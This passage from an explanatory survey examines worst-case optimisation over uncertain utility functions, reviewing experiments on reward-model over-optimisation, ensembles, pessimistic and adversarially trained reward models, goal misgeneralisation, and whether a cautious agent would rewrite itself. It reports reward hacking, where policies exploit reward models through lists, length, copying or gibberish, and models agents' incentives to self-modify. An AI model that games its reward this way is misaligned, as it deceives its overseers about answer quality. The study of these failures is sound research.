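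*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner that predicts a set of possible labels. One example is an app that suggests emojis for a message. The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if the label that occurs is outside its set, and an underconfidence mistake if its set includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out. The problem involves no rewards or utilities, but a utility uncertainty set can go wrong in the same two ways, by omitting V or by including functions that the evidence should have excluded.

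Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the smallest achievable number of mistakes over N rounds is constant, proportional to √N or proportional to N, depending on the class of hypotheses. The results assume that the true hypothesis belongs to the class. Even then, learning sets can be much harder than learning single answers. Suppose one of n questions permits only the label 1, and the others permit both 0 and 1. An opponent who picks the questions and labels can force n − 1 mistakes. With n hypotheses that each give a single answer to every question, a learner never needs to make more than log₂ n mistakes. Sets are harder to learn because seeing a permitted label doesn't show whether the other label was permitted too.

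The first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner also deals with uncertain environments. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested it on small problems in which the state never changes. In one problem, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, which give 1 point with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also occasionally loses the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is which, but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky.

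When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 9.6. A Bayesian agent that put the risk at 1% had a median regret of 609.6, while one that put it at 99% matched the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

The comparison favours the infra-Bayesian agent because the failing Bayesian agent's prior was so far off. The reported regrets imply that the trap took away 1,000 points about once in a hundred pulls. At that rate, a Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave rewards more often would avoid that arm whenever the probability of a risky world was above 4%. The experiment therefore supports planning for the worst case over using a prior that nearly excludes the danger, but it provides little evidence against a moderately cautious prior.

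### What happens if the set is wrong?

A confidence set contains the true weights with high probability only if the true utility has the assumed form. Suppose V is missing from the set S. Take any function f in S, and let δ(x) be the amount by which f overrates x, or zero if it doesn't. For the chosen lottery μ*,

Φ(μ*) ≤ μ*(f) ≤ μ*(V) + μ*(δ),

and therefore

μ*(V) ≥ Φ(μ*) − μ*(δ).

The floor falls by the average error under μ*, which is small if δ is small for every answer. But the company can normally check δ only for ordinary answers, and the optimiser chose μ* for its high worst-case score. A lottery can score highly in the worst case because it is good or because every function in S overrates it, so choosing lotteries by that score can again favour errors.

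The inequality holds for every f in S, so the smallest of these reductions applies. An error is dangerous only if every member shares it, because any member without it keeps the score down. Such errors are likely when all the members have the same features or come from the same ratings.

More data can make this worse. In the example of overlong answers, suppose that readers abandon any answer longer than three pages, so such answers are worth nothing. Ratings of half-page and one-page answers don't show this, so the company keeps fitting curves in d and d². With 1,000 ratings, the cautious optimiser writes about two pages, which are worth 1.58. With 10,000 ratings, it writes 3.24 pages and calculates a guaranteed value of 1.71, but the true value is 0. The additional ratings made the set smaller without bringing it closer to V.

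The company can allow for such errors if it can limit their average size under the reference distribution. Suppose some f in S has ν(δ) ≤ η. Then μ(δ) is at most η times the largest value of μ(x)/ν(x), and the score

Φ(μ) − η · max μ(x)/ν(x)

coarsens V again. It combines the ellipsoid with the penalty that leads to quantilizers. The cost is that the optimiser can no longer extrapolate. If people never write more than one page, any lottery that includes a longer answer scores −∞, even if the fitted curve is right.

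### What happens if the set is too wide?

A company worried about leaving V out could enlarge the set. In the example with 10,000 ratings, raising β from 1 to 10 has the same effect as discarding all but 100 of them. The optimiser then writes 1.15 pages instead of 3.24, and at β = 100 it writes nothing.

A set can also be too wide because the agent does not learn from its observations. Aryal and colleagues tested a choice between two arms whose chances of giving a reward could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always picked the second arm, which guarantees a chance of at least 0.4, and would do so even if the first arm had given rewards more often a million times in a row. They defend this behaviour by arguing that an opponent might be making the first arm look attractive as bait. If there is no opponent and the true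 chances stay at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent loses an average of 0.3 points per round forever.

The company can more easily notice that its set is too wide than that it omits V. A set that is too wide produces a low floor, which the company can see before it acts, and it can respond by collecting more ratings. If the set omits V, the floor can still be high, so the company may not notice the mistake.

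### Computing the worst case

If the uncertainty set is an ellipsoid and the list of answers is short, finding the best lottery is a standard convex optimisation problem. An assistant has too many possible answers to list, and its utility functions may be neural networks. But companies have methods that approximately maximise a single reward function, and *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives (2017)* shows how to use such a method to optimise for the worst case.

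The algorithm is a repeated game between an adversary and a solver. The adversary gives each candidate utility function a weight, and the solver finds an option that does well on the weighted average. The adversary then increases the weights of the functions on which that option did badly. After many rounds, the algorithm returns an even mixture of all the options the solver found.

The two candidate functions, which score a long and a short answer as (2, 8) and (10, 3), show why this works. With equal weights, the answers average 6 and 5.5, so the solver picks the long one. That answer does badly under (2, 8), so the adversary gives (2, 8) more weight. Once that weight passes 7/13, the short answer has the higher average and the solver switches. The weight then keeps moving back and forth around 7/13, and the solver picks the long answer in about 5/13 of the rounds. The resulting mixture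 has a worst case of about 5.69, the highest possible.

With N candidates and T rounds, the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as √(ln N / T). If the solver always comes within a given factor of the best average, the mixture comes within the same factor of the best worst case, apart from this error. The solver only has to optimise averages, but it must do so reliably for every weighting the adversary might choose, and reinforcement learning on language models does not guarantee this.

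The output is a mixture, and replacing it with a single option can be much harder. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* proves that finding a single option with a good worst case is NP-hard in general, even with an exact solver and a modest number of candidates. No efficient method therefore exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Prediction tasks in which the loss is a convex function of the prediction are an exception, because one can average the predictions. In a test on handwritten digits with altered backgrounds, individual networks had an average worst-case loss of 1.31, and averaging their predictions gave a worst-case loss of 0.34.

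An assistant can pick one of the trained policies at random before it starts writing, even though it can't average two written answers into a third. An infrafunction scores lotteries, so this random mixture of policies is an acceptable solution. The hardness result matters if the company requires a fixed answer to each question, for instance so an auditor can check it in advance. To use the mixture, the company must store every policy in it or train a single model to imitate them all, and an imperfect imitation may not keep the mixture's guarantee.

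## Do robust objectives reduce over-optimisation in experiments?

To test a cautious objective, experimenters need to know the true value, V, of the answers it leads to. Nobody can compute V, so most experiments use a second, larger model in its place.

### The gold-reward test

The experimenters treat a large reward model's scores as the truth. This "gold" model labels the better answer in each of many pairs, and the experimenters train a smaller proxy model on those labels. They then optimise for the proxy's score and record both scores. Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

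Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, developed the test at OpenAI. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

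d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α measures the early gains and β measures how quickly they erode. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The second returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Best-of-n rarely gets that far, because its KL divergence grows only as log n. If the peak came at n = 1,000, the gain would not disappear until n reached about 50 billion. KL divergence grew much faster in reinforcement learning without a penalty, roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

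Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. They also found that larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence, so it worked like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

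Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed errors can't explain a falling gold score, because a higher proxy score would still mean a higher true value on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves towards answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences instead of a gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact curve. There is also no accepted formula for the effect of the number of comparisons, which would be the most useful part of the curve for a company deciding how many ratings to buy. *Revisiting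 scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied this number without finding an explicit law.

### Inverse reward design

Earlier work tested caution in small simulated worlds where the experimenters wrote the true reward themselves. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, but good evidence only about the situations the designer had in mind. If two true rewards would have led the designer to write the same function, the agent should consider both possible.

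They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour in the training environment. With w for the true weights and w̃ for the written ones,

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · average true reward under w of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training).

Bayes' theorem turns this into a probability distribution over w. The agent draws a sample of weights from the distribution and plans for the worst of them, so the sample is its uncertainty set.

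The test world, Lavaland, is a grid that a robot crosses to reach a target. The designer's training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test map also contains 5% lava. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive through the lava, because the designer didn't think to penalise it. The cautious robot avoided lava reliably when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. It also did much better than the literal robot when it had only 50 raw sensor readings and no indicator for lava. Both robots did worse when the designer based the reward on a terrain classifier, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

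Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared two kinds of worst case. The first uses the worst single set of weights for the whole route. This rule would be an infrafunction if it were applied to the expected reward of a random mixture of routes. The second uses the worst weights for each step separately, which extends the option-by-option minimum to individual steps. The stepwise rule was substantially more robust.

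They suspect that the small sample of weights was responsible. Suppose a route crosses three unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled set of weights has an independent one-half chance of marking each terrain as dangerous. With ten samples, there is a 99.7% chance that every terrain is marked as dangerous by at least one sample, but only a 74% chance that at least one sample marks all three. The whole-route rule accounts for the full danger only if such a sample exists. This makes it harder in practice to approximate an infrafunction with a handful of utility functions.

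Planning for the worst case also required a benchmark to measure rewards against, as it does when utilities come from comparisons. The robot's typical behaviour in training worked best. Whatever the benchmark, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable.

### Worst-case and variance-penalised ensembles

With language models, experimenters usually represent uncertainty by an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the gold-reward test on ensembles of five. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and most of the proxies had 44 million. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

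They compared three ways of combining the five scores for each answer: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, all three improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Sampling with the minimum or the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but sampling with the mean did when the labels were noisy.

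Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with weight 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the score considerably.

All three methods give each answer a single score, so the policy maximises an ordinary utility function. The mean corresponds to an uncertainty set with one member. The minimum is taken separately for each answer, so its uncertainty set contains every function that gives each answer at least its lowest score.

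The variance penalty corresponds to the set of all functions at or above the penalised score. That score can be lower than every ensemble member's score, and it can fall when a member's score rises. If two members score an answer 10 and 0, the mean is 5 and the variance is 25, so with λ = 0.5 the penalised score is −7.5. Raising the 10 to 12 lowers it to −12. The penalty also depends on the units, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

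### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test data, but they disagreed on answers selected by best-of-n sampling. Models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than models that shared one.

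Ensembles worked better when their reward models came from different pretraining runs. On a summarisation task, best-of-n sampling with a single large reward model beat the original policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble from five runs raised it to 90%. Taking the minimum score across the ensemble was generally worse than other ways of combining scores, although it slightly beat the mean for small models on this task.

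Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that the ensembles missed. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about 50% of its answers were in list form, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. When they trained a model to write high-quality summaries, its summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led the model to leave out numbers. In each case every ensemble member rewarded the change, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

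Taking the worst case over an ensemble can't correct errors that all its members share, and five models with the same data and similar architectures may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Ensembles whose members share more parameters need less compute but are unlikely to correct these errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output heads reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models, but its heads share nearly all their parameters.

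### Learning a pessimistic reward model

In 2025, several groups tried to make the reward model itself cautious. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, propose a method called PET. It starts with an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it in a game against a best-of-n sampler. The sampler looks for answers that score highly, and the reward model tries to lower the sampler's score relative to a reference policy while still predicting the recorded preferences. If ν is the reference policy and L(r) is the error of reward model r on the comparisons, PET looks for the r that minimises

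max μ(r) − ν(r) + βL(r),

where the maximum is over best-of-n policies μ. The uncertainty set contains every reward model the network can represent, but the βL(r) term makes those that fit the data badly less useful to the pessimist.

If we swap the order and give each policy its lowest value of μ(r) − ν(r) + βL(r), the result is an infrafunction, because each of these expressions is linear in μ. It is close to the earlier rule of scoring each policy by its smallest improvement over a status quo. However, PET keeps only the final reward model, and a company that maximises it may lose the guarantee. In the example of the long and short answers, suppose that (2, 8) and (10, 3) fit the data equally well and that the reference answer is worth 0 under both. The most pessimistic average of the two gives each answer about 5.69, so every policy scores the same on it, including always giving the long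 answer, which is worth only 2 if (2, 8) is right. Maximising this average therefore may not lead to the mixture that guarantees 5.69.

Xu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the network can represent the true reward, and it covers only best-of-n selection. But their main experiment used reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. A larger language model judged how often the smaller model's summaries were better than human ones.

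| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model ruined the policy, and pessimism prevented this. The policy trained with pessimism moved very far from the reference policy and still wrote good summaries, which supports Xu and colleagues' claim that a KL penalty can exclude good policies. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) criticises the KL penalty on similar grounds and instead penalises distance in the reward model's internal representation of answers.

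As a replacement for the KL penalty, though, PET gained almost nothing on summaries (40.8% against 40.2%). In direct comparisons with six other methods, its policy won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time. PET did better on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where it reached 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for ordinary training with a KL penalty and 95.0% for direct preference optimisation. This result is more convincing because the same model supplied both the preference labels and the final score, as in the gold-reward test. But both experiments used small models, and the advantage on a narrow task like positive tone may not carry over to general helpfulness.

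### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) look for errors in reward models directly. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write answers that one reward model scores above average and another scores very low. It adds about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as bad examples, then trains a new reward model and repeats the search. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeds.

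The search also worked on leading reward models of the time. Human judges agreed that it had found a real mistake in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. One model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation.

In the gold-reward test, policies trained on the hardened reward model reached only a slightly higher peak. The main benefit was stability. With real preference data, training continued to improve on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as ordinary training. This helps a company that can't observe V and so doesn't know when to stop. The method took about 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the final policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to one another.

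Adv-RM in effect trains one reward model to match a second model's low scores on answers where the attacker has found a large disagreement. This approximates the option-by-option minimum on those answers, although Adv-RM doesn't define an uncertainty set. Shared errors remain, because the attacker isn't directed towards answers that both models overrate.

Bukharin and colleagues also measured whether disagreement between reward models indicates a bad answer. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.70 on the adversarial answers but only −0.05 on ordinary answers, so penalising disagreement on ordinary answers mostly adds noise. An ensemble penalty may therefore do little good until the policy has moved far from ordinary answers.

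### Uncertainty about the data

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) optimises for the worst case over possible distributions of the questions and answers a model will encounter. Its uncertainty set contains distributions rather than utility functions, so it resembles an infradistribution more than an infrafunction. The set includes every distribution within total variation distance ρ of the training data, which means every distribution that can be reached by moving at most a share ρ of the probability. For a reward model, the worst case moves a share ρ of the weight from the comparisons the model fits best to those it fits worst.

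The table shows the accuracy of the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The base model is Gemma 2B.

| ρ | Average | Reasoning | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3 | 66.8 | 45.0 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 44.3 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 71.4 | 42.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 52.1 | 33.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 44.7 | 32.3 |

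The best average is 0.6 points above ordinary training, but each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so the gain may be chance. Reasoning improved, but accuracy on difficult chat fell at every ρ. The damage from too much caution is much clearer, since at ρ = 1 the model does no better than guessing. The adversary can then put all the weight on a single comparison, which may well be one that a rater got wrong. These figures measure accuracy on a fixed test, not what happens when a policy optimises the reward model.

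### Pessimism in best-of-N sampling

A company can also leave its models unchanged and be cautious only when it picks among sampled answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a case where an answer's features are normally distributed and its true value is a weighted sum of them. With N samples, the best possible selection rule gains M(N) standard deviations of true value on average. M(N) is the same average maximum as in the optimiser's curse, about 3.24 for N = 1,000 and close to √(2 log N) for large N.

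Ordinary best-of-N sampling gains only r · M(N), where r is the correlation between the fitted score and the true value. Suppose the true value depends on one feature, but the fitted score also includes 0.75 times a second, independent feature that the data barely cover. Then r is 0.8, and choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers gains 2.59 standard deviations of true value. A rule that treats the second feature's weight as uncertain, and so avoids answers that depend on it, can get closer to M(1,000), which is 3.24. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves that the right form of pessimism strictly improves on ordinary best-of-N sampling.

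This theorem doesn't cover over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' sense, because the true value never falls. As long as r is positive, r · M(N) keeps rising with N. A fall would require extremal Goodhart, as in the example of the overlong answers. In the theorem, pessimism helps by recovering some of the selection that the ordinary rule wastes on irrelevant features.

Experiments with PET give some evidence that pessimism helps in practice. On the summarisation task, Xu and colleagues compared best-of-n sampling under the ordinary and the pessimistic reward models.

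| Number of samples | Ordinary reward model | Pessimistic reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

The pessimistic model had the higher win rate at every sample count, but the ordinary model's win rate kept rising and the gap was smallest at 128 samples. If pessimism were mainly preventing over-optimisation, one would expect the gap to widen as the number of samples grew. Xu and colleagues also tried another pessimistic sampling method, InferenceTimePessimism, but left it out of their comparison because it did badly. They could use only 64 samples, whereas its inventors had used 8,192.

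### Minimax regret and misgeneralised goals

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when every reward it receives is correct. Suppose a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the corner of the maze in 99% of training levels. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner loses only 1% of the available reward, so training gives it little incentive to change.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) lets an adversary choose training levels where the agent's regret is high. The corner-seeking mouse has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary shows it many more of those levels.

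Using regret also avoids a problem with the plain worst case. Some levels may be impossible to solve, and an adversary that only minimised reward could keep choosing them without teaching the agent anything. Such levels have zero regret, because no policy could do better on them.

In the environment called Cheese in the Corner, all the adversarial methods learned the right goal when 1% of the underlying levels distinguished that goal from reaching the corner, and some needed even fewer. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels failed at some proportions where the adversarial methods succeeded. The adversary chose the distinguishing levels disproportionately often, except when one way of estimating regret was used in another environment, Keys and Chests. The method therefore depends on a regret estimate that can go wrong.

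Each level assigns a value to every policy, so minimising the largest regret maximises an infrafunction on policies. But the uncertainty is about which level the agent will face, and the correct reward is available in every level. If the company's reward model were wrong about overlong answers, the regret an adversary calculated from it would be wrong too.

### What would a test of infrafunctions look like?

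No published experiment seems to learn a set of plausible utility functions and then maximise a policy's worst-case expected value over that set, as *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* describes. The whole-route rule in Lavaland and PET's training game come closest, but the Lavaland experiments favoured the stepwise rule, and PET ends with an ordinary reward model.

The experiment would need only small changes to the ensemble tests. The company would average each reward model's scores over all the policy's answers and take the lowest average, instead of taking the lowest score for each answer. It could then use the repeated game between an adversary and a solver to find the policy.

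This might not beat the simpler option-by-option minimum. Suppose answers a and b both have a true value of 0, but one reward model scores them 10 and 0 while the other scores them 0 and 10. A third answer has a true value of 3, and both models score it correctly. Maximising the option-by-option minimum selects the third answer, because a and b each get a minimum score of 0. Maximising the infrafunction selects an even mixture of a and b, which gets a score of 5 despite having a true value of 0.

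The simpler rule is safe only if, for each answer, at least one reward model doesn't overrate it. This can be a different model for each answer. The infrafunction is safe only if some fixed average of the models overrates no answer. An ensemble with scattered, independent errors is more likely to meet the first condition. The infrafunction should do better when the reward models represent coherent rival views of what is good, one of which is right.

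### Does a gold reward stand in for human values?

In the gold-reward test, the gold model generates the training labels, so U and V are the same except where the experimenters add noise. The test therefore measures learning error. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out the mismatch between labels and human intentions. A method that passes the test may therefore still produce answers that flatter raters.

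The test can understate even learning error. The gold model is usually a language model of the same general type as the proxy, and a blind spot they share doesn't count as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of this when they judged the same policies with two evaluators. The one trained on the same preference data as the reward models detected less reward hacking than the one trained without that data.

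Bukharin and colleagues used Nemotron 70B as the gold model in Adv-RM's synthetic experiments, and it was also one of the reward models they attacked. Human judges confirmed that 83% of the attacks on it succeeded, including the answers with gibberish in the middle. A policy could therefore earn a high gold score with answers that readers wouldn't want. Replacing the gold model with a general-purpose language model doesn't solve this problem, because such models can disagree widely. On the same set of attacks, DeepSeek-R1 judged that 71% had succeeded, while Llama 405B judged that only 24% had.

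The test is still useful for ruling methods out. A method that can't control learning error when the labels come from a single consistent model is unlikely to do better with human raters, whose labels are noisier and may be biased. A company can infer less from success, especially about stronger models. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for policies that could.

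## Would an agent keep its infrafunction over time?

In the experiments above, the company set the objective and the policy could not change it. A more capable agent might be able to rewrite its own program, or write another to replace it. A cautious objective then gives lasting protection only if the agent has no reason to remove the caution.

The usual worry is that an agent that randomises has a reason to rewrite itself to stop. Suppose four equally common answers have proxy scores of 10, 6, 2 and 0, and an assistant gives each of the top two half the time. Its expected proxy score is 8. If it cares only about the proxy score, it can gain 2 points by rewriting itself to always give the top answer. An ordinary utility function never favours mixing in a worse option, so every agent that has one faces a similar incentive.

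Appel proposes changing the goal itself, so that randomising is no longer a restriction on an agent that wants something else. Suppose the assistant maximises the infrafunction for an average proxy error of at most 2.5 under ν. The even split has a floor of 3 and the top answer alone has a floor of 0, so the assistant would lose 3 points by its own standard if it became a plain maximiser. A commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), by the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen, had already announced the idea, saying that quantilizing agents can be reflectively stable, which means that they have no wish to change how they make decisions.

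That comparison covers a single decision. Over a longer period the agent learns things, and its preferences may turn against its own earlier plan.

### A coin that the agent wants to flip again

Suppose the assistant can give answer a or answer b, and the candidate utilities are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it gives a with probability p, its worst-case expected value is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which peaks at 1/2 when p = 1/2. So it plans to flip a fair coin and give a on heads and b on tails.

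The coin lands heads. If the assistant now scores its options the same way, giving a is worth 0 in the worst case, because (0, 1) may be right. Another flip guarantees 1/2, so it flips again. The second flip leaves it in the same position, so if flips are unlimited it never answers.

Suppose that only one more flip is possible and that it lowers the score by 0.1 points under both candidates. Whatever the first result, the assistant flips again, because that guarantees 0.4 points rather than 0. Obeying the first flip would have guaranteed 0.5. If the assistant foresees this, it will give up as much as 0.1 points beforehand to rewrite itself so that it can't flip twice. An agent that reapplies its infrafunction from scratch at every step therefore has a new reason to modify itself.

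### The update rule

A history h is the record of everything the agent has done and observed so far. After h, Appel's agent replaces its infrafunction Φ with an updated one, Φₕ. Judged by the original Φ, maximising Φₕ from then on must do at least as well as maximising any other infrafunction.

The update depends on the environment and on the agent's policy for every history that doesn't begin with h. Let P(h) be the probability that h occurs. For each candidate f in the uncertainty set S, let C(f) be the part of its expected value that comes from cases where h doesn't occur. The updated candidate is

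fₕ(x) = P(h) · f(x) + C(f),

where x is any complete history that begins with h. The updated score of a lottery μ over such histories is

Φₕ(μ) = inf [P(h) · μ(f) + C(f)], taken over all f in S.

The constants C(f) change the agent's choices because they differ between candidates. A candidate that has a high value in the other branches gets a larger constant, so it is less likely to be the worst case in this one. Multiplying by P(h) would not change any choice, since the factor is the same for every candidate.

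After heads in the coin example, the assistant's plan for tails is still to give b.

| Candidate | Value from the heads branch | Constant from the tails branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | p/2 | 0 | p/2 |
| (0, 1) | (1 − p)/2 | 1/2 | 1 − p/2 |

The first total is never above the second, so the updated score is p/2. This is highest at p = 1, so the assistant carries out a. The score is then 1/2, the same as the original plan guaranteed. Flipping a second time would lower the score to 0.2.

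The assistant sometimes still randomises after the update. Suppose the first coin lands heads 90% of the time and the assistant plans to give b after tails. If it gives a with probability p after heads, the totals after heads are 0.9p and 1 − 0.9p. The assistant then sets p to 5/9, which brings the overall chance of a back to one half.

### Why the updated agent sticks to its plan

Appel's Theorem 3, on dynamic consistency, establishes that this rule meets the requirement for any known environment, any history h and any policy elsewhere. The proof is short. Keep the policy elsewhere fixed, and let μ be the lottery over complete histories that results from some way of continuing after h. Since h either occurs or doesn't, the expected value of f under the whole policy is

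P(h) · μ(f) + C(f).

Taking the infimum over f gives the whole policy's score under Φ, which is Φₕ(μ) by definition. Ranking continuations by Φₕ is therefore the same as ranking whole policies by Φ. An agent that switched to another objective after h could not find a continuation that scores higher than the one that maximises Φₕ.

The theorem allows ties. After heads, a plain maximiser of (1, 0) would also give answer a, so the assistant would lose nothing on that choice by becoming one. If a third answer were available after heads, worth 1.1 under the first candidate and −10 under the second, the updated assistant would still give answer a, but the plain maximiser would give the third answer, lowering the plan's expected value under the second candidate from 0.5 to −4.5.

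A more serious limitation is that the theorem takes the rest of the policy as fixed, so an agent can be consistent in every branch and still follow a poor plan. Suppose half of all questions come from experts and half from beginners, and the assistant can add a long explanation or leave it out. Leaving it out is worth 0. Under one candidate, adding it is worth 4 for an expert and −2 for a beginner, and under the other these values are reversed. Always adding it is worth 1 on average under both candidates. But if the assistant expects to leave it out for beginners, adding it for experts contributes 2 under the first candidate and −1 under the second. The worst case is below 0, so the assistant leaves it out for experts too. The same calculation applies to beginners, so changing one branch alone doesn't help and the guarantee stays at 0. To guarantee 1, the assistant has to choose its whole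 policy at the start and use that policy to calculate the constants.

### The influence of branches that didn't happen

The update depends on what the agent would have done in other branches. Appel calls this undesirable and notes that the corresponding update for infradistributions has the same property. In the coin example, an assistant that had planned b for heads and a for tails would give b after heads. Two assistants with the same candidates and observations can therefore act differently because of what each would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

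The assistant must also remember its plan correctly. If it wrongly believes after heads that it would have given a on tails, it gives b. If it remembers its plan correctly after tails, it also gives b. It therefore always gives b, so its guarantee falls to 0.

The constants also may not represent a benefit that anyone receives. If (0, 1) is right and the coin lands heads, the reader gets an answer worth 0. The constant of 1/2 comes from the tails branch, where the reader would have done well. Other readers do receive that benefit when many similar questions are each decided by a fresh flip, but nobody does when the decision is made only once.

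Economists have argued over the same problem for people who use a set of probability distributions. Another of Ellsberg's urns holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet that pays 1 on black or yellow is worth 2/3, but one that pays 1 on red or yellow is worth only 1/3 in the worst case, so a cautious person chooses the first. Someone then draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. If the person updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, the chance of black is now anywhere from 0 to 2/3 and the chance of red anywhere from 1/3 to 1. Red has the better worst case, so the person wants to switch bets. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have paid and the person would have been indifferent. The person therefore clearly preferred the first bet beforehand, even though neither announcement would leave them preferring it.

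One response is to accept the change of mind. On this view, a branch that can no longer happen is irrelevant, and a person who expects to switch should plan for it. The opposing response is to keep to the plan. In a reply collected in *All of Jeremy Gillen's Comments + Replies*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the standard names for these policies in sequential choice generally. A sophisticated chooser makes a series of separate decisions, while a resolute chooser picks a contingency plan at the start and sticks to it. Appel's agent behaves like a resolute chooser, but it need not overrule its current preferences, because its updated score already favours the plan.

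Another response is to allow only sets where the conflict can't arise. For utilities, this means S must also contain every combination of one candidate for the heads branch with another for the tails branch. Economists call the corresponding sets of probabilities rectangular. The worst case then splits into a separate worst case for each branch, and the constants no longer affect the choice. But giving a on heads and b on tails now guarantees nothing, because one of the added candidates makes b the good answer after heads and a the good answer after tails. It is odd to worry about this when the branches come from a coin, since the coin doesn't change what is good for readers. The worry is more reasonable when the branches are experts and beginners, whose needs may be unrelated. With the added combinations, the explanation might be worth −2 to both groups, so leaving it out is the right cautious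 choice.

### How much does the error bound do?

The main objection to Appel's argument, apparently from Gillen, is in the comments on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*. He likes infrafunctions as a description of what mild optimisers want, but thinks that assuming a limit on average proxy error hides most of the difficulty. If the limit holds, an ordinary quantilizer is already stable and needs no update rule.

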